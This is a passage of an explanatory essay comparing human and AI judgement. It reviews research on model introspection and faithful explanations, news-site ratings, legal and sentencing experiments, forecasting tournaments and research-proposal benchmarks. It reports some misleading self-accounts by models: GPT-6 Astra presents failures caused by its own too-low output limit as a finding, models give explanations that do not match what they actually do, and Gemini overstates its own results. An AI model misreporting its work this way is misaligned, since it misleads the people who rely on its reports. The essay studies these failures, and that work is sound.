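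Training also affects what a model can report. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detect injections best after post-training, when they write as an assistant. The paper also cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa, who trained models specifically for this task. The trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training examples. The 20% that Lindsey measured is therefore not a fixed limit, though training on the task may give a model a special-purpose detector rather than a general ability to observe itself.

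### Using an explanation to predict a model

Most people who read a model's explanation want to know what the model will do in the next case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how well explanations serve this purpose. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

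The researchers divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation adds 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, so they were informative, though most of the wrong predictions remained wrong.

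To test whether any sensible explanation would help in this way, whoever wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families of models, a model's own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but explanations from another family still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, too, mostly give the reasons an onlooker would guess.

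Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average gain of 6%, and most useful on diagnosing diabetes, at 43%.

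These results do not contradict those of Singh and colleagues, because the two teams measure different things. Mayne's team measures whether an explanation helps predict a model's future answers. An explanation can do this without describing the process that produces those answers. Anyone who believed Haiku's story about carrying the 1, for example, would correctly predict its answer to 36 + 58. Singh's team asks how a report comes about, and a report can be useful even if no part of the network observed another. If a model has learned to give age a lot of weight in heart disease, the same learning may lead it to write about age.

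Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that kind of shared cause. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for 100 fictitious characters with different preferences. One character, Gregor Samsa, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and little about its price. The preferences were random and the training examples contained only choices, so the model could not describe the preferences by using common sense or repeating something it had read.

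The model learned to choose according to the intended preferences long before it could describe them accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with those preferences, but its descriptions of them correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe anything. At the early stage, it was much like the people with the stockings, because its choices followed a real pattern that its descriptions largely missed.

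The researchers then scored how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to describing. In versions of the model whose self-descriptions were accurate, the two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. In versions that chose equally well but whose self-descriptions were poor, the average was 0.08. At least for simple preferences like these, this similarity offers a way to tell the two kinds of version apart without reading their descriptions. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose about as well as the large one, but their descriptions tended to run opposite to their choices.

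## News outlets and court cases: people and models judge the same material

Researchers can also study judgement by giving people and models the same material and comparing their verdicts, without relying on explanations. In 2025 a group in Rome did this with news websites, and two legal scholars in Chicago did it with a war crimes appeal. The models often agreed with expert raters about the websites and followed the law more closely than judges did in the appeal, but both groups doubted that this was good judgement.

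### Rating 2,286 news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models to label English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. Their developers have since replaced all six. The researchers gave each model the text of a site's homepage but no definition of "reliable". They compared the models' labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate sites against written criteria such as accuracy, correction of errors and disclosure of ownership. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

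The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, of which Llama 4 Maverick called 35% unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%. A second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, had rated 916 of the same sites as having low, medium or high credibility. The models often matched more than 90% of its low and high ratings, but GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium sites unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%. The models could only choose between reliable and unreliable, and neither label exactly fits a medium site, so the figures for medium sites show how severe these two models were.

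The errors had a political slant. Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than others, and they tended to overrate sites in the centre and on the left. The researchers compared 40 sites from each combination of political leaning and reliability, so the slant is not simply due to one side having more unreliable sites. They attribute the slant to the training text, where extremist language and misinformation often occur together. A respectable conservative newspaper may share some vocabulary with conspiracy sites and be rated lower as a result.

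Each model also listed the homepage words that it said had decided its rating. For unreliable sites these often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news" for reliable ones. The lists fit the researchers' explanation of the slant, but they are the models' own accounts of how they reached their ratings, and such accounts can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers, but it had used a different method.

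In another test, which did not depend on such accounts, the researchers gave the models only a site's web address. They measured performance by the F1-score, which combines the share of the wanted sites that a rater finds with the share of its picks that are right, and has a maximum of 1. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 with the homepage to 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. GPT-4o mini could therefore have reached nearly the same score from what it had learned about the sites in training.

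### Fifty people follow the same steps

The researchers then designed a procedure that both people and a model could follow. They recruited 50 people in Italy with no training in assessing sources. Each person chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, and said whether each site was reliable. The session took 15 to 20 minutes.

Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, split among several copies of the model. One copy chose and ranked the criteria, and two more downloaded the homepage and up to two articles. Five others each scored the site on one criterion, and a final copy read their assessments and gave the verdict.

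Gemini and nearly all the people ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently placed ownership transparency among its top three criteria, but people rarely chose it and often put it last when they did. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

The people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. Gemini caught all the unreliable sites among the 27 it could open, but it also rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. A rater that called every site unreliable would also catch all the unreliable ones, so this result is weak evidence by itself that Gemini could tell the two kinds apart.

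### Do different criteria mean that a model does not judge?

Loru and colleagues conclude that when people delegate evaluations to models, statistical approximation replaces human judgement. They call this epistemia, "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". In their view, people probably assess accuracy by understanding what they read, and models by using associations between words.

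The ranking of criteria can't support that conclusion, because it is hard to think of a ranking that would have counted in the model's favour. Both the participants and Gemini put factual accuracy first, and the researchers read this as a likely sign of deliberate reasoning in people but of learned associations in the model. Gemini gave more weight to ownership transparency than the participants did, which put it closer to professional fact-checkers, and the researchers suggest that its training included fact-checking benchmarks. If it had given more weight to tone, as the participants did, the researchers could have said that it learned this from human writing.

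The results with web addresses are better evidence because they show how much a model can do without reading the homepage. But a librarian can also recognise a notorious hoax site by its address without reading it, and we would not say that the librarian lacks judgement. The test also doesn't show that a model ignores the homepage when it has one, and Gemini's score improved when it was given the text.

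To conclude otherwise, Loru and colleagues would have needed a test in which the outlet's name and the evidence supported different ratings. For example, they could have put a reliable outlet's articles under a hoax site's address, or deleted the ownership statement from a page and changed nothing else. If the ratings followed the articles, and deleting the statement lowered only the ownership score, that would be good evidence that the model was applying its criteria to the content. If the ratings followed the address, the researchers' interpretation would have much stronger support. People could take the same test, and some would probably rate by the address too.

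University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* describes a similar test. Models assessed the same text differently depending on who they were told had written it, and were strongly biased against Chinese authors. So labels can sway a model's verdict when the content stays the same, as Loru and colleagues suspect. Measuring how much the content matters would require changing the text and keeping the label.

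The models in the Rome study also could not answer that a homepage gave them too little information, because the prompt allowed only "reliable" or "unreliable". Yang and Menczer (2024) audited eight models in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* and found that the larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information.

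Walter Quattrociocchi, who co-wrote the Rome study, has since described epistemia in Scientific American as people's mistake of taking a model's fluent language for truth. People could make this mistake whether or not models judge, and the Rome experiment didn't test for it because the participants never saw a model's ratings. Quattrociocchi also argues that a model can't know when it is hallucinating because it can't represent truth. This is hard to reconcile with the signals inside some models that help predict whether an answer is right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the argument to seven differences between people and models.

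Rulings written for a Polish legal exam are a clearer example of fluent text that could mislead a reader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. The examiners observed that GPT-4.1's rulings could look professionally drafted to non-experts, but found severe flaws in the legal analysis.

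### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had based that experiment on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and published the judges' results in 2016. According to Norton and Rapoport (2025) in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, the judges and the model received the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute.

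The appeal came in four versions. The defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court had either followed precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point, or departed from it. According to the textbook view of appeals, precedent should affect the outcome and sympathy for the defendant should not.

GPT-4o decided as the textbook recommends. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Legal scholars call this strict application of rules formalism. Precedent affected the judges less, and sympathy did influence them. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

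Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version told it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the paper that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Claude also wrote that this tendency was deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture, but the experiment did not examine the architecture.

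Later experiments suggest that instructions matter more. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

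So these models could respond to considerations of justice, but they were bad at weighing justice against a rule when both applied to the same case. They treated the instruction as settling which consideration counted. This is stronger evidence of poor judgement than GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes appeal, because a judge who always followed precedent there might be doing the job properly.

### Whether formalism makes a worse judge

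In the introduction to *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better or worse judge, and say the answer may depend on questions about the nature of law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries. But in a later passage, which Norton and Rapoport quote, Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They add that GPT-4o performed nearly the same as students, so it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better ones.

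The argument from students is weak, because professional judges could be better than students overall and still give too much weight to how likeable a defendant is. Similarly, an experienced surgeon operates better than a student but may wash their hands less carefully, and a program that washed as carefully as the student would not be a worse surgeon for that reason.

The experiment also had no measure of which outcomes were just. It showed that sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but not whether it made them fairer. The 31 judges were split across four versions, so each version had only about eight, too few to work out when and why judges departed from precedent.

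Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes a practice that fits neither side neatly. If the law and the evidence compel her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". She may then rule from the bench instead of issuing a written opinion, add a footnote explaining why she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers beforehand that they may regret the ruling and suggests they settle. Researchers who recorded only who won in an experiment would class her as a formalist and miss most of what she does.

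Posner and Saran later ran a similar comparison between GPT-5 and 61 federal judges in *Silicon Formalism*. Lawtee describes the case in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*: a driver offered a friend a ride, and the friend was hurt in an accident. The judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule names the deciding fact, such as the place of the accident, while a standard leaves more to the judge, who might have to decide which state has the closest connection to the case.

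GPT-5 followed the law every time and the judges did not. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the law allows. Discretion does not excuse errors in applying a rule, and the judges made those too. They made fewer than with the standard, but the difference could have been due to chance. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, mentions occasional mistakes of fact as well as law, and mistakes of fact are hard to defend as wisdom gained from experience.

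Posner has also compared a model's verdicts with his own on a task that depends less on applying rules. Months after he graded a large contracts exam, he and an assistant ran the same papers through ChatGPT. He reports in University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that the two sets of grades were very highly correlated, although he had given the model little guidance. The correlation shows only that he and ChatGPT ranked the students similarly, and their grading could have the same faults. Still, it counts against the idea that models match experts only where a rule determines the answer.

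### Sentencing by 123 retired judges

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), Perry, Elyoseph and colleagues compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and GPT, Gemini and Claude models gave in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

Consistency is a virtue here. Every judge read the same facts, so the differences between their sentences could not be due to the case itself. An offender who gets eight years has good reason to complain if another judge would have given four.

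The comparison may favor the models, however, because the judges were 123 different people, whereas asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one judge 123 times. Different models can disagree far more than one model's repeated answers suggest. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* covers 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes up and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Each was very consistent, but a client's advice would have depended almost entirely on which one the lawyer used.

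Perry and colleagues also argue that the models' sentences were more accurate than the judges'. Nobody knows the correct sentence, and unlike the outcome of a forecast, it won't become known later, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. All the models deviated less from this average than the judges did. The researchers reason that a model that deviates less is also closer than the judges to any plausible correct sentence.

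A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the typical judge is and still be less accurate. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and they are 2.4 years away from it on average. A model that always gives 7 years is only 1 year away. If the correct sentence is 6 years, the model does better than the typical judge. But if it is 2 years, as one of the judges thought, the model is wrong by 5 years and the judges are wrong by an average of 4. And if the judges all punish too harshly, a model that stays close to their average will too.

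### Lending money to strangers

Consistency seems less desirable when a model consistently relies on the wrong facts. Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover ran 43,200 simulations in which five models made decisions about people in five scenarios, such as how much money to lend or donate. The study also drew on about a thousand human participants, according to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People*. Lerman and Dover examined how a model's decision depended on the person's competence, integrity and benevolence (goodwill towards others), and on details such as age, gender and religion. They call a model's willingness to rely on someone "effective trust", a term that does not imply that the model feels anything.

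Both people and models favoured competence and integrity. According to AlphaGalileo's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People*, the models did so more rigidly and often more extremely. Personal details unrelated to trustworthiness also changed the models' decisions. TechRadar's *'They are not human'* reports that older people frequently got more favourable outcomes and that religion had strong effects, especially where money was involved. Gender affected the decisions of some models. These differences appeared even when everything else about the person was identical.

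Dover said that AI's biases can be more systematic, more predictable and sometimes stronger than people's. A predictable bias is easier to find, because a researcher can change one detail and run the same decision thousands of times. But an applicant who meets a biased loan officer can try another bank, and switching banks won't help if both use the same biased model. The models did not all share the same biases, so a bank's choice of model could determine who gets a loan.

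*LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested models on judicial tasks, found a similar tension between consistency and fairness. Bias was lower when models were more inconsistent and higher when their predictions were more accurate. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* also found that, in an experiment with sexual assault cases, models varied less than human jurors and needed more persuading to convict, but had the same psychological biases.

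### Which facts should change a verdict

A good verdict changes when a relevant fact changes and otherwise stays the same, so we have to decide which facts are relevant before we can tell whether consistency is a sign of judgement. The retired judges disagreed although no fact had changed, and the models in Lerman and Dover's study changed their decisions because of a person's religion, both of which are faults. People disagree about whether a judge in the war crimes appeal should respond to the defendant's character at all, so they can accept every number in the experiment and still disagree about who judged better.

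Nobody defends some of the influences on human judges. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, in which the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Critics have replied that the order of the cases may explain part of the pattern. If hunger does explain it, even a critic of formalism should grant that models have an advantage here, because they don't get hungry.

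Other variation among judges may be useful. Posner and Saran see an advantage in human judges having different philosophies and ways of reaching decisions. Katz and Zamir generally regard consistency as a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings. One danger is that a single model deciding every case would repeat any error in all of them. When judges disagree, a higher court can compare their answers, and the disagreement itself is a sign that the question is hard.

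Posner also objected in his lecture that models produce plausible legal arguments that may not be what motivates their decisions. By his own account, much the same is true of judges, who publicly justify their decisions in one way and actually make them in another. Models learn from published opinions, which contain what he calls the official story of law, so they learn the reasons judges give without the pressures and sympathies behind them. This may explain the models' formalism, but it is an awkward argument for human judges because it faults models for deciding cases much as judges claim to.

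Posner's other argument concerns cases so close that they could go either way. In those cases, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This argument does not depend on who reaches better verdicts. Judgement in this sense requires someone to be answerable for the outcome, and a model could match every judge's decision without meeting that requirement.

Posner expects judges to keep their jobs but rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes, sometimes without acknowledging it. In a late 2025 survey, 61.6% of the 112 US federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily, according to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*.

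## Forecasts and research proposals: judgement scored against outcomes and experts

Unlike the retired judges' sentences, forecasts eventually have a known correct answer. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March, and how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. People and AI systems gave probabilities, which anyone could check against the outcomes a few weeks later.

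A model can do well on an exam because its training data contained the answers. Metaculus (2026) points out that this can't happen when nobody knows the answer yet. A web search can find evidence but not the result. The forecaster has to decide how much the evidence matters in each case and how confident to be, because misplaced confidence lowers the score.

### How the Brier score works

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 95%, and events of this kind happen 70% of the time.

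| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |

The 95% forecast scores slightly better than the 70% forecast if the event happens, but much worse if it doesn't. Here 70% has the best average score, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Someone with no idea can say 50% and never score worse than 0.25. Most factual benchmarks, by contrast, give a lucky guess a higher score than "I don't know".

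Good calibration is not enough for a good score. *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus's account of its early 2026 tournament, reports that 33% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "yes". A forecaster who answered 33% every time would have been right on average and scored 0.22. Doing better requires telling likely events from unlikely ones.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus regularly runs tournaments between bots and ten professional forecasters, whom it picks for their record on the site. A bot is a program that passes each question to one or more language models and submits a forecast. In the spring tournament, the bots had an hour and a half for each question and the professionals had three days. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. For the bot team, it chose the ten bots that had done best on questions the professionals did not answer. It combined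 the forecasts of each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

To compare the teams, Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a question that ends in "yes",

score = 100 × ln(b/p)

where b is the bot team's probability of "yes" and p is the professionals'. A negative score means that the bots gave less probability to what happened. If the professionals said 60% and the bots said 49%, the score is about −20, which was the bots' average in the second quarter of 2025.

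| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest gap between the AI and professional teams on 1 December. The gap is like the difference between forecasts of 60% and 59.8%. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Metaculus had projected in February that AI might pass the professionals by mid-2027, but the two teams were already statistically indistinguishable that spring.

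A single question can decide such a close contest, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasts near zero when the event happens. Suppose the professionals give an event 10%, the bots give it 1%, and it happens. The bots lose 230 points. Over the 99 questions that both teams answered in spring, that would lower their average by 2.3, which is more than the gap between the teams that season. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Two teams can therefore have nearly the same average even if they judge the questions differently.

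The best individual forecasters in the tournament were still people. When Wilson ranked professionals and bots individually, professionals took the first four places and six of the first ten, down from nine of the first ten in spring.

People and machines also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen compares recent tournament placings to exhibition results and doesn't think they prove that AI is as good as people. But a year earlier the same forecaster had thought the best models could not compete with the best people on political and social questions.

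Metaculus's own bots, which each use one model and a standard prompt, have been less successful in the Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in spring 2026. It was in the top 3% of more than a thousand entrants, but only in the middle of the 54 who answered most of the questions.

### What search and averaging contribute

Some of the best forecasting systems combine models from different companies, which investigate separate parts of a question and then debate the answer. Mantic, a British start-up, gives its system paywalled data. Developers can also rerun a bot on past questions, using only the information available at the time, and correct its mistakes. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

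Searching for information probably accounts for much of the bots' success, but there is little direct evidence for this. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran DeepSeek-R1 with eleven research set-ups, including one with no research. The version with AskNews, a news service, did better than the version without research, but their margins of error overlapped. The test may have been too small to show a clear difference, or the model too old to make good use of the news.

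Telling the Future describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. The system can do research in half an hour that would take the writer a week. The writer now believes that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

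But what a model does with the information matters too. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, one of which reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version won all eight comparisons. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 with less, although both versions used the same prompt and the same news service. (These points compare a bot with the other bots, not with the professionals.)

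Averaging the bots' forecasts improved their score a little, though the difference could be due to chance. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The professionals' forecasts were also combined, and they could read one another's comments, so averaging gave the bots no special advantage. Metaculus had also combined the bots' forecasts in 2025, when the bots lost badly, so averaging alone can't explain how they caught up.

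### Copying the market

Another contest, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, equivalent to always giving a 68% probability to whatever turns out to happen. The superforecasters scored 0.081, equivalent to always giving 72%. By July 2026, AI models and superforecasters were probably level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

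Critics object that forecasters on this benchmark can see the current prediction market price for some questions. That price reflects many people's bets and is already a good forecast. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that an AI that follows the market will also follow the market's overreactions. It describes an occasion when superforecasters barely changed their forecasts about the US Federal Reserve and turned out to be right. This is weak evidence, because it is a single occasion and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. But a system that stays close to the market price may get its score from the judgement of the people who set that price. This objection applies less to the Metaculus tournament because the bots could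 not see the professionals' forecasts, although a bot with web search could find betting odds on some questions.

Models may also do worse on conditional forecasts, which people need for making decisions. A government considering a policy, for example, wants to know what will happen if it goes ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around November 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts thought that the newer systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

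### Confidence before and after a task

In a 2025 paper in *Memory & Cognition*, Cash and colleagues tested whether people and chatbots learn from finding out how well they did, which forecasting contests do not show. Both groups predicted American football games and Oscar winners, answered trivia questions and tried to recognise sketches, and said how confident they were. People and chatbots were overconfident to a similar degree. Afterwards, people tended to adjust their estimates to how they had done, while the chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often did not. On average, Gemini recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches, but then estimated that it had recognised about 14. The chatbot versions tested are long out of date, so the results are not a guide to current ones.

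The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) describes a Trinity College Dublin project in which fans and AI agents gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each match of the 2026 football World Cup. The researchers scored everyone against the betting odds. Partway through the tournament, the AI agents averaged 158 points below the odds and the people 725 below. The AI agents' lead was smaller over people who had predicted more than half of the matches, so casual participants accounted for part of it.

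The World Cup scores, like those of ForecastBench and Metaculus, depend on both calibration and knowledge of the subject. A fan who knows little about football but admits it could be better calibrated than an agent with a higher score. The Dublin team also hoped to learn how people and agents use the results of earlier matches, which is closer to what Cash and colleagues measured.

### Choosing between research proposals

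Nobody can tell within weeks whether a research proposal was worth funding, and most people never find out what a rejected proposal would have produced. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore compares models' choices with those of experienced researchers. The benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an expert preferred.

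Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a comparison between two proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. To estimate how well people would do on the benchmark, they checked these preferences against the scores of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who agreed with the preferences 77% of the time.

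The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, and each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best at general work. By August 2026, models had not improved at this task as much as they had at forecasting and mathematics, though Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

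Baig and colleagues give some reasons for the failures. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on this. When both proposals were written for the same question, removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

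Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18 pairs, compared with the nine expected by chance. It may have been consistently applying the wrong standard to those pairs. Its overall agreement also rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that its low score at the quickest setting was partly due to too little reasoning.

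The experts were not very reliable judges either. Before they talked, one researcher's preference matched those of the other discussion pair 53% of the time, which is about chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards, but it made the researchers' confidence a better guide to whether others would agree. Before the discussion, strongly held preferences matched 59% of the time and weakly held ones 56%. Afterwards the figures were 68% and 46%. Talking to a colleague seems to have helped the researchers recognise which of their opinions others would share.

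The 77% therefore measures how well people do on unusually clear cases, after a discussion that the models did not have. A reader who commented on *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could have been right.

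*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a standard closer to an outcome. It had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and propose what to study next, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the scientists' papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

A model could also have had a good idea that everyone else missed, so experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. They rated the proposals lower than the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, which counts against the idea that they were good ideas others had missed. However, the comparison favours the scientists, because a published paper describes an idea that someone has already made work. A fairer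 comparison would include proposals that scientists wrote and later abandoned.

### Research work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch scores a model by the share of the requirements for a human employee that its work meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that involved judgement.

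In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the output limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, and someone reading only the write-up would have had no reason to doubt the conclusion. A careful researcher would have checked the settings after seeing so many missing answers.

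Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's general index of ability.

Epoch has handed basic charts over to models, and Hong and colleagues dropped them from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. But when they gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic, it included too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. The models could also suggest promising research directions, but had difficulty turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. Similarly, the models in *IdeaTaste* found the right topics more easily than the right concrete approaches.

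## Brian Cantwell Smith's argument that machines calculate but do not judge

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith would probably have described GPT-6 Astra's failure to check its own settings at Epoch AI as reckoning without judgement. He distinguished the two in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), three years before ChatGPT, and argued that no existing or proposed form of AI would lead to genuine intelligence.

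### Reckoning and judgement

Reckoning is Smith's word for skilled calculation with representations, such as sentences or numbers, by a system that does not understand what they represent. A till can add up a shop's takings, but only the shopkeeper knows that the numbers stand for money. Judgement, by contrast, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" Smith means fair and open-minded, not uncaring. His argument runs roughly as follows:

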